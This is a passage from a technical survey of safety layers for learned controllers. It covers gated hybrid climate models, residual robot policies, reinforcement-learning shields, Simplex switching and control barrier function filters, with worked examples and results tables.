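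| Correction | Gate | Columns switched off | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Without winds | None | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Without winds | Support vector, temperature | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| With winds | None | 0% | 2.43 (crashed after 38 days) | 3.39 |
| With winds | Min-max, temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| With winds | Support vector, temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
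| With winds | Support vector, temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

Without a gate, the upper air near the equator kept getting hotter until the model crashed. The best gate cut the temperature error by 27% compared with the uncorrected model, even though it switched off the correction in about half of the columns. The min-max gate prevented the crash but more than doubled the error.

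The simple equation suggests why. Suppose the learned correction raises a to 1.02 and closing the gate brings it back to 0.9. The state drifts outwards while the gate is open and returns while it is closed, so the state ends up hovering near the gate's boundary. A loose gate has a distant boundary, so it leaves a large permanent error. This fits what Sanford and colleagues saw with the min-max gate. The warming at the equator stopped growing but never went away, and the gate stayed closed for nearly every column there. The best gates closed before the warming took hold. Such a gate only works if the base model is stable on its own, because the base model runs alone when the gate is closed.

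Sanford and colleagues got their best results when the gate closed for 40–60% of columns. Fading the correction out made little difference, with temperature errors of 1.45–1.61 K compared with 1.58 K for the equivalent on-off gate. These scores all come from the simulated year that supplied the training data, so they may be too optimistic. The gate checks only whether a column resembles the training data, so detecting a change in the right correction for such columns requires monitors that use labels or statistical tests.

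### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

A recent successor to the gate is a sliding mix. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network on data from one climate model and used it in another, called ICON. The network predicts the effects of convection, the rising of warm, moist air, for which ICON already has a conventional formula. It also predicts its own error, which sets the weight λ:

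mixed output = λ·(network) + (1 − λ)·(conventional formula)

The program ranks the predicted error against the predicted errors on held-out data from the first model. In the version the team studied most closely, λ is 1 below the 10th percentile and 0 above the 60th, and falls linearly in between. If conditions in ICON had been like those in the held-out data, λ would have averaged 0.35. It averaged 0.67, so the network predicted smaller errors in an unfamiliar model than in the first one. Heuer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of considerable distribution shift and suspect that the network is overconfident. They also say that Sanford and colleagues' gate might be more reliable on unfamiliar data, though it takes more work to set up.

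In a one-year run, the mix of the conventional formula and a network had an error of 0.39 mm/day in average rainfall by latitude, compared with 0.49 for the formula alone and 0.60 for a network alone. But the team had chosen the mix's settings because they scored best on that measure. Over 20 years, the mix's error was 0.380 and the formula's was 0.382, so the advantage almost disappeared.

Mixing didn't make the long runs stable either. Most of the networks explained about 89% of the variance in stored data, yet the original runs failed after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the inputs during training. They accepted a drop of up to 20 percentage points in explained variance to get a network that responds smoothly to small changes in its input, which in the simple equation means a larger e and a smaller a. The model then ran stably for 20 years, even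 with the network alone.

Another approach is to train the network while its corrections feed back into the model. NeuralGCM, an atmosphere model from 2024, combines equations for large-scale air flow with a network for everything smaller. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) reports that NeuralGCM was trained on runs of 6 hours up to 5 days. The training program scores the whole run, so it penalizes a correction that looks good for one step but makes later steps worse. To do this, it must calculate how a change in the network's output affects later states, which requires physics code written for that purpose.

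Training in the loop hasn't removed the problem. The same paper holds the average surface pressure of NeuralGCM's atmosphere constant to keep its simulations stable. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) mentions a risk of long-term instability and describes earlier experiments with warmer oceans, in which NeuralGCM reproduced several expected effects of 1 or 2 degrees of warming but departed from physics-based expectations at 4 degrees.

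Shu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wine in an Old Bottle*, train a network to correct an ocean model in three stages. The network trains first on single corrections from stored data, then on four corrections in a row with the ocean model running in between, and finally on ten-day runs that continue from its own earlier output. Under fixed rules, each correction can move heat and salt within an ocean layer but can't add or remove any, and the program scales down any correction that exceeds a set size. In 100-day forecasts, the corrected model had lower errors than both the coarse ocean model and networks that forecast without an ocean model. The tests used an idealized basin, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a real ocean.

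In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), ECMWF tried reversing the roles by nudging the physics model towards a learned model's forecast. The nudging acts only on large-scale patterns and leaves smaller-scale details to the physics model. Large-scale forecasts kept their skill for up to 1.5 days longer in the tropics and 12–18 hours longer elsewhere. The learned forecast comes from a separate run, so errors in the physics model don't feed back into it.

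### A learned term on top of a fixed controller

A robot's controller also works in a loop, because each command changes the position from which it computes the next one. In *residual policy learning*, the command is the sum of two parts:

u = π_H(s) + π_θ(s)

An engineer designs the fixed controller π_H, and reinforcement learning supplies the learned term π_θ. Two groups published this idea in December 2018. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) improved on the original controllers in six simulated tasks. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) used a real robot arm, which had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over.

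The fixed controller succeeded in all 20 attempts when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when their starting angles varied by up to 20 degrees. After about three hours of training, the combined controller succeeded in 15 of 20. It had learned to nudge the blocks into place, which is hard to program by hand.

Johannink and colleagues point out that the fixed controller can be proved stable only if the learned term is ignored. The proof also covers only the arm's movement, not whether the blocks stay upright.

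One way to keep some of the guarantee is to limit the learned term to ±δ. Let x be the gripper's distance from its planned path in millimetres. The fixed controller removes 10% of the distance per step, and disturbances add at most D:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + (learned term) + (disturbance)

If x is no larger than 10(δ + D), the next x is at most 9(δ + D) + (δ + D), which is 10(δ + D) again. The gripper therefore never gets further away than that, whatever the learned term does. A safety layer gives the same kind of worst-case guarantee.

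Limiting the learned term is only useful if the fixed controller has margin to spare. Suppose the gripper hits something when it is more than 20 mm off its path. With disturbances of up to 1.5 mm per step, the fixed controller alone keeps it within 15 mm, which leaves room for a δ of 0.5 mm. With disturbances of up to 2 mm, the gripper can already stray the full 20 mm, and even a tiny learned term could cause a collision. If wear raises a from 0.9 to 0.95, the guaranteed maximum distance from the path doubles. If a is above 1, no limit on the learned term helps, because the controller is unstable even without it.

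Kwa and colleagues used a loose limit of this kind in their climate model. They capped the learned heating at 0.002 degrees per second, or about 7 degrees per hour, which is three times the range in the training data. This cap blocks absurd predictions but still allows a lot of drift.

A tight limit also has a drawback, since a learned term that can barely move the arm can't fix a large mistake. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes an earlier method that allowed only a simple linear learned term to preserve the fixed controller's guarantees, and argues that this greatly limits how good the result can be. The alternative is to give the learned part more freedom and have a backup controller take over when necessary. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes combining a limited learned term with a fixed constraint layer, but has no results yet.

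In newer work, the base is often a learned policy. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a robot arm to imitate 20 human demonstrations, then froze it and added a learned term. A human operator watched the training and took over whenever the robot was about to fail. The learned term was trained to predict the difference between the frozen policy's action and the operator's, which served as the trusted reference. These training examples come from states that the robot reached by itself, which are missing from nudging data.

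The table shows success rates over 50 starting positions, averaged over three training runs for the methods that learn on the robot.

| Task | Frozen policy (20 demonstrations) | With human-guided learned term | Imitation only (100 demonstrations) | Learned term without human guidance (100 demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36% | 100% | 84% | 4% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28% | 96% | 60% | 0% |
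| Inserting a lid | 44% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 88% | 80% | 0% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The last column shows how much damage a learned term can do. With 100 demonstrations, imitation alone succeeded 60–92% of the time, but almost every attempt failed when a learned term that explored without help was added. Training lasted only 20 minutes for the easy task and 45 for the others, so that method might have recovered with more time. Iavorskaia and colleagues' own version penalizes large corrections during training but sets no hard limit on them, so it has no worst-case guarantee despite its high success rates.

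## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A shield lets most actions through and blocks only those that could lead to a violation, whereas a cap on a learned term restricts every command, including harmless ones. To identify the actions to block, a program has to check every possible future in its model of the environment, so the model usually has a limited number of discrete states.

### A game against the wind

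Könighofer and colleagues explain shields with the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid in windy weather. In a small version of their example, the drone moves one cell north or east per step, but a southwest wind can push it northeast instead. A building fills cells 5A to 5D, and the other cells are clear. The specification is that the drone never enters a building cell.

The model lists the possible results of each action. For example, flying north from 4C leads to 4D or, if the wind blows, to 5D. An absolute guarantee has to hold no matter how likely the wind is to blow, so the program treats the situation as a *safety game* with two players. The drone picks an action, and an opponent then picks the worst possible result. A strategy that is safe against this opponent is safe whichever of the listed results the wind causes.

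The program solves the game by working backwards from the crashes:

1. Mark all unsafe states.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible result that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The set of marked states is then a *fixpoint*, meaning another round would not change it. The unmarked states form the *winning region*. The table shows the round in which the program marks each cell of the example.

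| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | round 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| A | safe | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

Round 1 marks 4A, 4B and 4C, because flying east from there hits the building and flying north may hit it too. Cell 4D is also next to the building, but flying north from it leads to 4E or 5E, both clear. In 3A and 3B, either action can lead to a cell marked in round 1, so round 2 marks them. Round 3 adds 2A, and round 4 adds nothing.

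Every state in the winning region has at least one action whose possible results all lie in the region, since otherwise the program would have marked it. A drone that starts in the region and takes only such actions therefore never leaves it. The shield is a table of these actions. In 1B it allows both directions, but in 1A it blocks flying east because that may lead to 2A, even though the earliest possible crash is four moves away.

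The result depends heavily on the available actions. If the drone could hover in place regardless of the wind, no clear cell would be dangerous.

Some specifications depend on the past, such as "whenever a happens, b must happen in the next step". In *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) handle this rule with a small automaton that has three conditions: nothing is due, b is due next, or the rule is broken. The program pairs each state of the environment with each condition and treats any pair in which the rule is broken as unsafe. The grid's 25 cells become 75 pairs, and the same algorithm still works. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

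### Shields that allow small risks

The safety game treats unlikely results the same as likely ones. This is a problem with sensors and motors, which rarely fail but could fail at any time. If the opponent can make every sensor fail at every step, there may be no safe action left. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shield that allows actions whose risk is low enough.

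This shield needs a model with probabilities, called a *Markov decision process*. It gives the chance P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the machine takes action a in state s. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. For other states, x(s, 0) = 0 and:

risk(s, a, h) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a)·x(s′, h − 1)

x(s, h) = the smallest risk(s, a, h) of any action a

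This is a *dynamic program*, which computes the values for one step, uses them to compute the values for two steps, and so on. The shield allows an action if its risk, calculated assuming that the machine acts as safely as possible afterward, is at most a threshold ε.

Suppose the wind diverts the drone 10% of the time. Flying north from 4C then carries a risk of 0.1, since the drone is clear of the building once it reaches 4D. From 4B, it hits the building immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches 4C, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The table gives the results for a horizon of ten steps.

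| Cell | Risk of north | Risk of east | Allowed with ε = 0 | Allowed with ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 0.0009 | north | both |
| 2A | 0.001 | 0.026 | neither | both |
| 3A | 0.028 | 0.263 | neither | north |
| 3B | 0.01 | 0.181 | neither | north |
| 4B | 0.19 | 1 | neither | neither |
| 4C | 0.1 | 1 | neither | neither |

With ε = 0.03, the shield lets the drone fly north from 3A. The wind then pushes it into 4B one time in ten, and there the shield allows no action. A probabilistic shield therefore needs a fallback for states outside its winning region. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a preset action such as landing, or the least risky action available.

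The horizon h is usually finite because risk accumulates. A risk of 0.1% per step grows to 63% over 1,000 steps and approaches certainty over an unlimited time, so a shield with an infinite horizon would be almost as strict as one with an absolute guarantee. The designer can instead set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

If the horizon is unlimited, the program has to repeat the calculation until the values settle. Stopping early is dangerous because the values rise from 0, so an unfinished calculation understates the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses methods that also compute an upper limit on the risk, and bases the shield on that limit.

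### A limit per step and a limit for the whole run

Even with exact probabilities, ε doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a machine that takes four steps and has two actions. Action A is always safe, and action B leads to a bad state 10% of the time. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1, so the machine may use B once.

At every step, the shield calculates that using B once and only A afterwards carries a risk of 10%, so it allows B. But the machine can choose B again at later steps. Using B twice carries a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and using it four times carries a risk of 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because the alternatives have their own. Banning B works here, but in other models such a strict rule can leave the machine with no allowed action. Keeping track of past risks is harder to compute and restricts the machine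 even when those risks led to no harm.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that this type of shield gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and can violate the specification in practice. Goodall and colleagues' tutorial presents three ways to limit the total risk.

The simplest approach is to set a threshold for each step in advance so that the thresholds add up to at most ε. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) mentions an equal split of ε/T for a run of T steps. In the example, each step's threshold is 0.025, so the shield never allows B, although the specification would permit it once.

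A more flexible method keeps a running budget, which starts at ε. The shield allows an action if its risk fits within the budget, and otherwise substitutes the safest one. After each step:

new budget = lowest achievable risk from the new state + (old budget − risk of the action taken)

In the example, using B leaves a budget of 0, so the shield blocks B from then on. Using A leaves the budget at 0.1. The rule works because the average new budget equals the old one. The lowest achievable risk after an action, averaged over its possible results, is the action's own risk, so the two cancel on average. A crash has a risk of 1, so the budget after a crash is always at least 1. If the probability of a crash were greater than ε, the average budget would exceed ε, which is impossible.

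Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the learner decide how to distribute the budget. Suppose an action leads to one place 10% of the time and to another 90% of the time, and the budget is 0.5. The learner can choose any next budgets α₁ and α₂ that satisfy:

0.1·α₁ + 0.9·α₂ ≤ 0.5

Neither α₁ nor α₂ can be below the lowest risk achievable in the corresponding place. If only the second place offers a reward worth taking a risk for, the learner can set α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 0.55. Every policy trained this way provably respects the overall limit, both during and after training. The best such policy also gets close to the highest reward that any safe policy could achieve. Both results require a known model of everything that affects safety.

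### Before or after the choice

A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* lets it propose any action and replaces unsafe ones. Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the learner but requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, so it is easier to add to an existing system.

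A post-shield can confuse learning. Suppose the drone in 1A proposes flying east, the shield makes it fly north, and the drone later earns a reward. If the training program credits the reward to east, east looks as good as north and the drone has no reason to stop proposing it. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the action that the machine carried out. A pre-shield avoids the problem because the proposed action is always the one carried out. But a learner trained behind a pre-shield has no experience of the blocked actions, so it may well choose them if someone removes the shield.

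A shield's effect also depends on which action it substitutes for an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, and the safe action that the learner rates highest. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that always replaces unsafe actions with stopping. They trained a policy on a small grid and then put obstacles that the shield could detect across its route. The policy crashed without the shield, but with it the policy stopped in front of the obstacles and stayed there.

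The proposed shield uses a model to simulate how the policy and the shield will interact over the next few steps, and picks a safe action that is predicted to lead to good results. In the obstacle test, looking one step ahead was enough to find a way around, with routes on average 6% longer than the shortest one. In another test, where a gate on the route was closed for the first few steps, the simple shield did better because waiting at the gate happened to be the best action. Predicting two steps ahead instead of one raised the computing time in the obstacle test from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

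Shielding can speed up learning or slow it down. A learner that can't crash spends more time on useful experience. Jansen and colleagues report that with a shield, learning took orders of magnitude fewer attempts in the arcade game Pac-Man and in a simulation of service robots. But Könighofer and colleagues note that a strict shield can prevent the exploration needed to find the best policy, and that visiting unsafe states can help a learner learn its task.

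For some learning algorithms, there are proofs that they eventually find the best policy in any Markov decision process. These proofs still apply with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. For a post-shield S, its probabilities are:

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, S(s, a))

The learner then finds the best policy the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield. This argument holds only if the shield is fixed. If S changes during training, for example because its threshold adapts to the learner's progress, P′ changes too, and the usual proofs no longer apply.

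### Two drone demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee with pre-shields on simulated drones. In each test, the drone had to deliver a package. It received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for every step.

In the first demonstration, a second drone shared the grid. The shield's model assumed that this drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held whatever the second drone did. The results are averages over five training runs. The shielded learner never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded learner crashed repeatedly but eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a similar reward, so the shield's benefit was in training.

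The second demonstration had buildings and wind. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used three thresholds.

| Shield | Learned route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest route, through a narrow gap | Most violations in training |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Faster learning and higher reward than with no shield or ε = 0 |
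| ε = 0 | Long way around the building | Fewest violations, lower final reward |

The unshielded drone took the risky route despite a penalty for crashing. The time saved can outweigh a penalty, but a shield blocks the action regardless of the reward.

The demonstrations tested the shields in the same grid worlds that their models were based on, so the results show only what a shield does when its model is right.

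Pranger and Könighofer ran similar tests on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded learners fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling in throughout.

### Caution and computing cost

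A common objection is that shields are too cautious, especially when they give absolute guarantees. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of their grid, and a shield that has to avoid all of those cells leaves the agent little room to move.

The main reply is to allow a small risk, which worked well in the second drone demonstration. Another is that a shield never blocks an action it has classified as safe, so it doesn't affect a learner that proposes only such actions. But the classification itself can be too strict, which weakens this reply. A more precise model, such as one that limits the obstacle's speed or direction, helps only if the actual obstacle stays within those limits.

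A shielded machine can also get stuck, as the policy did in front of the obstacles. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety specification, because however long the drone takes, it could still arrive later. As a partial remedy, Könighofer and colleagues describe blocking actions that would make arrival impossible, such as using so much battery that the drone can't reach the target. Adding a deadline also turns the requirement into a safety specification, because missing the deadline violates it.

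The algorithms' running time is a more basic limit. It is proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of features. A robot described by six quantities, each divided into 100 levels, has a trillion states. For continuous systems like this, engineers often use other tools, such as barrier functions.

Designers can make the model smaller by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. Goodall and colleagues use a version of Pac-Man in which the player collects coins while avoiding a ghost. A model that includes the coins needs a separate state for every combination of remaining coins, so 20 coins multiply the number of states by about a million. But the coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the shield can ignore them. The learner's input still includes the coins, and it learns to collect them.

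Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, although real applications may need far more. The tools are more limited, and Pranger and Könighofer know of only one program, their own Tempest, that computes shields for probabilistic environments. In 2026 they released TempestPy, which connects Tempest to standard reinforcement learning software so that users can add a shield in a few lines of Python. TempestPy stores every state separately, so it works only for small models. It generates models automatically for some test environments, but users have to write the model for any other environment. Pranger and Könighofer say this takes considerable effort and expertise that few reinforcement learning researchers have.

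Shields require even more computation if the machine can't observe the exact state. The shield then has to work with the set of states that the machine might be in. It must find an action that is safe for all of them and leads to another set for which such an action exists. There may be no such action even if each state is safe individually, because one might require turning left and another turning right. The drone's grid has 21 clear cells, which form about two million different sets.

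*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into parts and computes a smaller shield for each, which reduces the number of sets and limits their size. Another option is to compute only some of the safe actions, which keeps the guarantee but makes the shield more restrictive.

### Dependence on the model

The most serious objection is that a shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. In the example with 10% wind, flying north from 3A carries a risk of 2.8%, so a shield with ε = 0.03 allows it. If the wind actually diverts the drone 30% of the time, the risk is about 22%, but the shield still allows the action because its table hasn't changed.

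The absolute shield from the safety game doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use the probability. But it relies on the model's list of possible results. It allows flying north from 4D because, in the model, wind can only push the drone northeast. A gust that pushed it due east would send it into the building at 5D.

One response is to build uncertainty into the model. If the wind is estimated to divert the drone between 5% and 15% of the time, the program can use whichever value in that range gives the highest risk. Goodall and colleagues mention this approach for models with unknown probabilities. It makes the shield more cautious, but the true value still has to lie within the range.

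Another reply is to learn the model. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that classical shields are only practical for known environments or simple specifications. Their method has three modes with different guarantees. If the probabilities are known, the limit on total risk holds from the start of training. If the program has to estimate them from experience, the guarantee becomes statistical. If the program instead learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee applies to what it eventually converges to. *ProSh* (2025) also aims to keep a learner safe during training without a known model, but its budget limits the expected cost of violations, with later costs counting less. This is weaker than limiting the probability of any violation.

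A neural network can learn to simulate complex environments such as video games. The shield then runs many simulations of a proposed action and allows it if few enough of them end badly. If 300 simulations all stay safe, the action's risk in the simulator is below 1% with 95% confidence. But running more simulations can't reveal a danger that the network never learned to simulate.

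## Switching and filtering in continuous control

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so a program can't store every state in a table as a shield for a grid does. For such systems, engineers usually start with a fallback they know is safe, such as braking to a stop, and let the learned controller act only while that fallback remains available.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version of this idea, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. It has an unverified *advanced controller* that does the job well, and a *backup controller* that engineers have proved keeps the system safe, though it may do the job badly or not at all. A *decision module* chooses which of the two controls the system.

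In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues summarize the switching rule. The backup controller's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. At every step, the decision module predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

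Suppose a car's backup controller brakes as hard as possible. Its recoverable region contains every state in which the car still has room to stop. In the earlier braking example, stopping from 20 m/s takes 25 metres. If the decision module checks ten times per second, the car travels 2 metres between checks at that speed. With 27 metres of room, the module lets the car hold its speed, because 25 metres will remain at the next check. With 26.5 metres, it switches to braking, because waiting for the next check would leave only 24.5.

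The safety proof covers the backup controller and the decision module, so engineers can retrain or replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a possible route to certifying learned controllers, and the first industry standard for such systems on unmanned aircraft follows the Simplex design. But they caution that a safety layer should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and can't substitute for that confidence.

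In the original design, the advanced controller stays off until a person switches it back on. An *unlatched* switch returns control to the advanced controller as soon as the danger has passed. This can cause *chatter*, in which the machine alternates rapidly between two very different commands. Hobbs and colleagues mention that chatter can wear out motors and make passengers uncomfortable.

The hardest part is proving that the backup controller works. If the system and its safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a backup controller and a switching rule with standard optimization methods. For nonlinear systems, there is no direct method.

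### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for that proof. Their decision module always stores a plan, which is a list of commands that it has already found to be safe. Each step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as parked at the side of the road.
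3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it, unless it is the only one left, in which case the machine keeps repeating it.

The system needs a safe plan at the start, such as staying parked. At each step after that, it either replaces the stored plan with another safe one or continues with the rest of the old one, which is still safe. The machine therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. The guarantee depends on the model used in the simulation and on the decision module.

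A decision module that rejects every new plan is also safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result they call *transparency*. The advanced controller stays in charge throughout if every command it proposes can begin a safe plan, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. The second condition is demanding. If the backup controller plans badly, the decision module will reject good commands because it never receives a safe plan that starts with them.

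Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that started on the edge of a circle and flew towards the opposite side, so that they would all meet in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks compress a lookup table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu was originally designed for two aircraft. The decision module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

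| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but sent them all on large detours, while Black-Box Simplex allowed much more direct routes. With 15 aircraft, the margin was only half a foot. That was enough because the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the decision module's model predicted, which real aircraft wouldn't.

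To allow for disturbances, the decision module must calculate all the states that a plan could lead to, known as the *reachable set*. For seven simulated robots with simple linear motion, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds. The 15 aircraft have 240 state variables and nonlinear equations, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that an existing method for calculating reachable sets would scale to that size.

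Even without disturbances, the simulation in the F-16 test may be too slow for real use. It runs 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system makes a decision every two seconds. A processor that simulated 15 aircraft one after another could simulate only about seven seconds ahead for each decision, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or several processors would help.

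### Handing control back and retraining

Black-Box Simplex returns control to the advanced controller as soon as it gets an acceptable plan. In a test with 12 simulated robots, it rejected ten plans, and all the robots still reached their targets. But the advanced controller doesn't learn from rejections, so it can make the same mistake again.

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller whenever the backup controller takes over. While the backup controller is running, the learned controller keeps outputting commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A program simulates each command for one step and gives it a reward, or a large penalty if the command would take the machine out of the recoverable region. The learned controller then trains on these results.

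The learned controller regains control when a simulation shows that it won't trigger another takeover in the next few steps. A simpler rule is to wait until the machine is far enough from the edge of the recoverable region. Both rules are stricter than safety requires, which prevents chatter, or rapid switching between the two controllers.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run whenever the backup would have taken over.

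| Retraining updates | Backup needed | Out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates. One likely reason is that retraining concentrates on the situations the rover gets into. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the rover would do elsewhere. The retrained controller still needed its backup in eight runs, so the switch remains necessary.

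The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by delivering insulin. The device can't remove insulin after an overdose, so the backup controller turns the pump off. Phan and colleagues started with a deliberately undertrained network, which needed the backup in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it needed the backup in none, though the undertrained network had left a lot of room for improvement.

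Phan and colleagues also compared ways of learning from an unsafe proposal, using the task of balancing a pendulum upright. Könighofer and colleagues recommend that a learner behind a post-shield should credit the action that the machine carried out. Phan and colleagues trained two learners this way, replacing each unsafe command with the backup controller's and training on the replacement. Without the backup, both learners proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 of 500 steps on average. Two other learners received a penalty for each unsafe command, and neither proposed any in testing. These results suggest that a learner trained on replacements still needs the safety layer, while penalties also teach the learner to avoid unsafe commands.

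### Filters that change a command slightly

A switch replaces the whole command, even when a small change would be enough. Many safety filters instead use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if h doesn't fall too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The positive number α limits how fast h may fall. It lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set but not at all at the edge. The condition keeps h at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there.

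For many machines, the command u enters the equations of motion linearly. The condition on h is then linear in u too, and the filter only has to solve a small optimization problem:

choose u to minimize |u − u_proposed|²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h, with u within the machine's limits

This is called a *quadratic program*, and reliable methods exist for solving it.

The braking car shows how this works. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

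h = d − v²/(2a)

The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, so:

dh/dt = −v − v·u/a

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With v = 20 m/s, a = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, h is 20 at 45 metres and the limit is 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 30 metres, h is 5 and the limit is 8 × (5/20 − 1) = −6 m/s², so the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. At 25 metres, h is 0 and the car must brake at the full 8 m/s².

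As long as h isn't negative, the limit never goes below −8, so the brakes can always achieve it. Otherwise, the quadratic program could have no solution when one is needed. This guarantee assumes that the road has enough grip, so on a slippery road the filter would act too late.

If the learned controller keeps proposing to hold its speed, the filter starts braking 45 metres from the obstacle. The braking increases smoothly to about 6.5 m/s², then eases off as the car slowly approaches it. A Simplex switch would not brake until the car was 25 to 27 metres away, and would then brake at 8 m/s².

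The disadvantage of the smoother stop is that the filter intervenes earlier. A controller that was going to brake at 6 m/s² from 35 metres would have stopped in about 33 metres without help, but the filter starts overriding it at 45. A larger α delays the intervention but makes the braking build up more suddenly. The filter first prevents a car from holding its speed at a distance of 25 + 20/α metres, which is 30 metres for α = 4. Engineers often call these filters "minimally invasive", meaning only that they change each command as little as the chosen h and α allow.

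Choosing h can be difficult. With h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain u, so the filter's condition would not limit the command. Multirotor drones have a similar problem, because a hovering drone has to tilt before its thrust can push it sideways.

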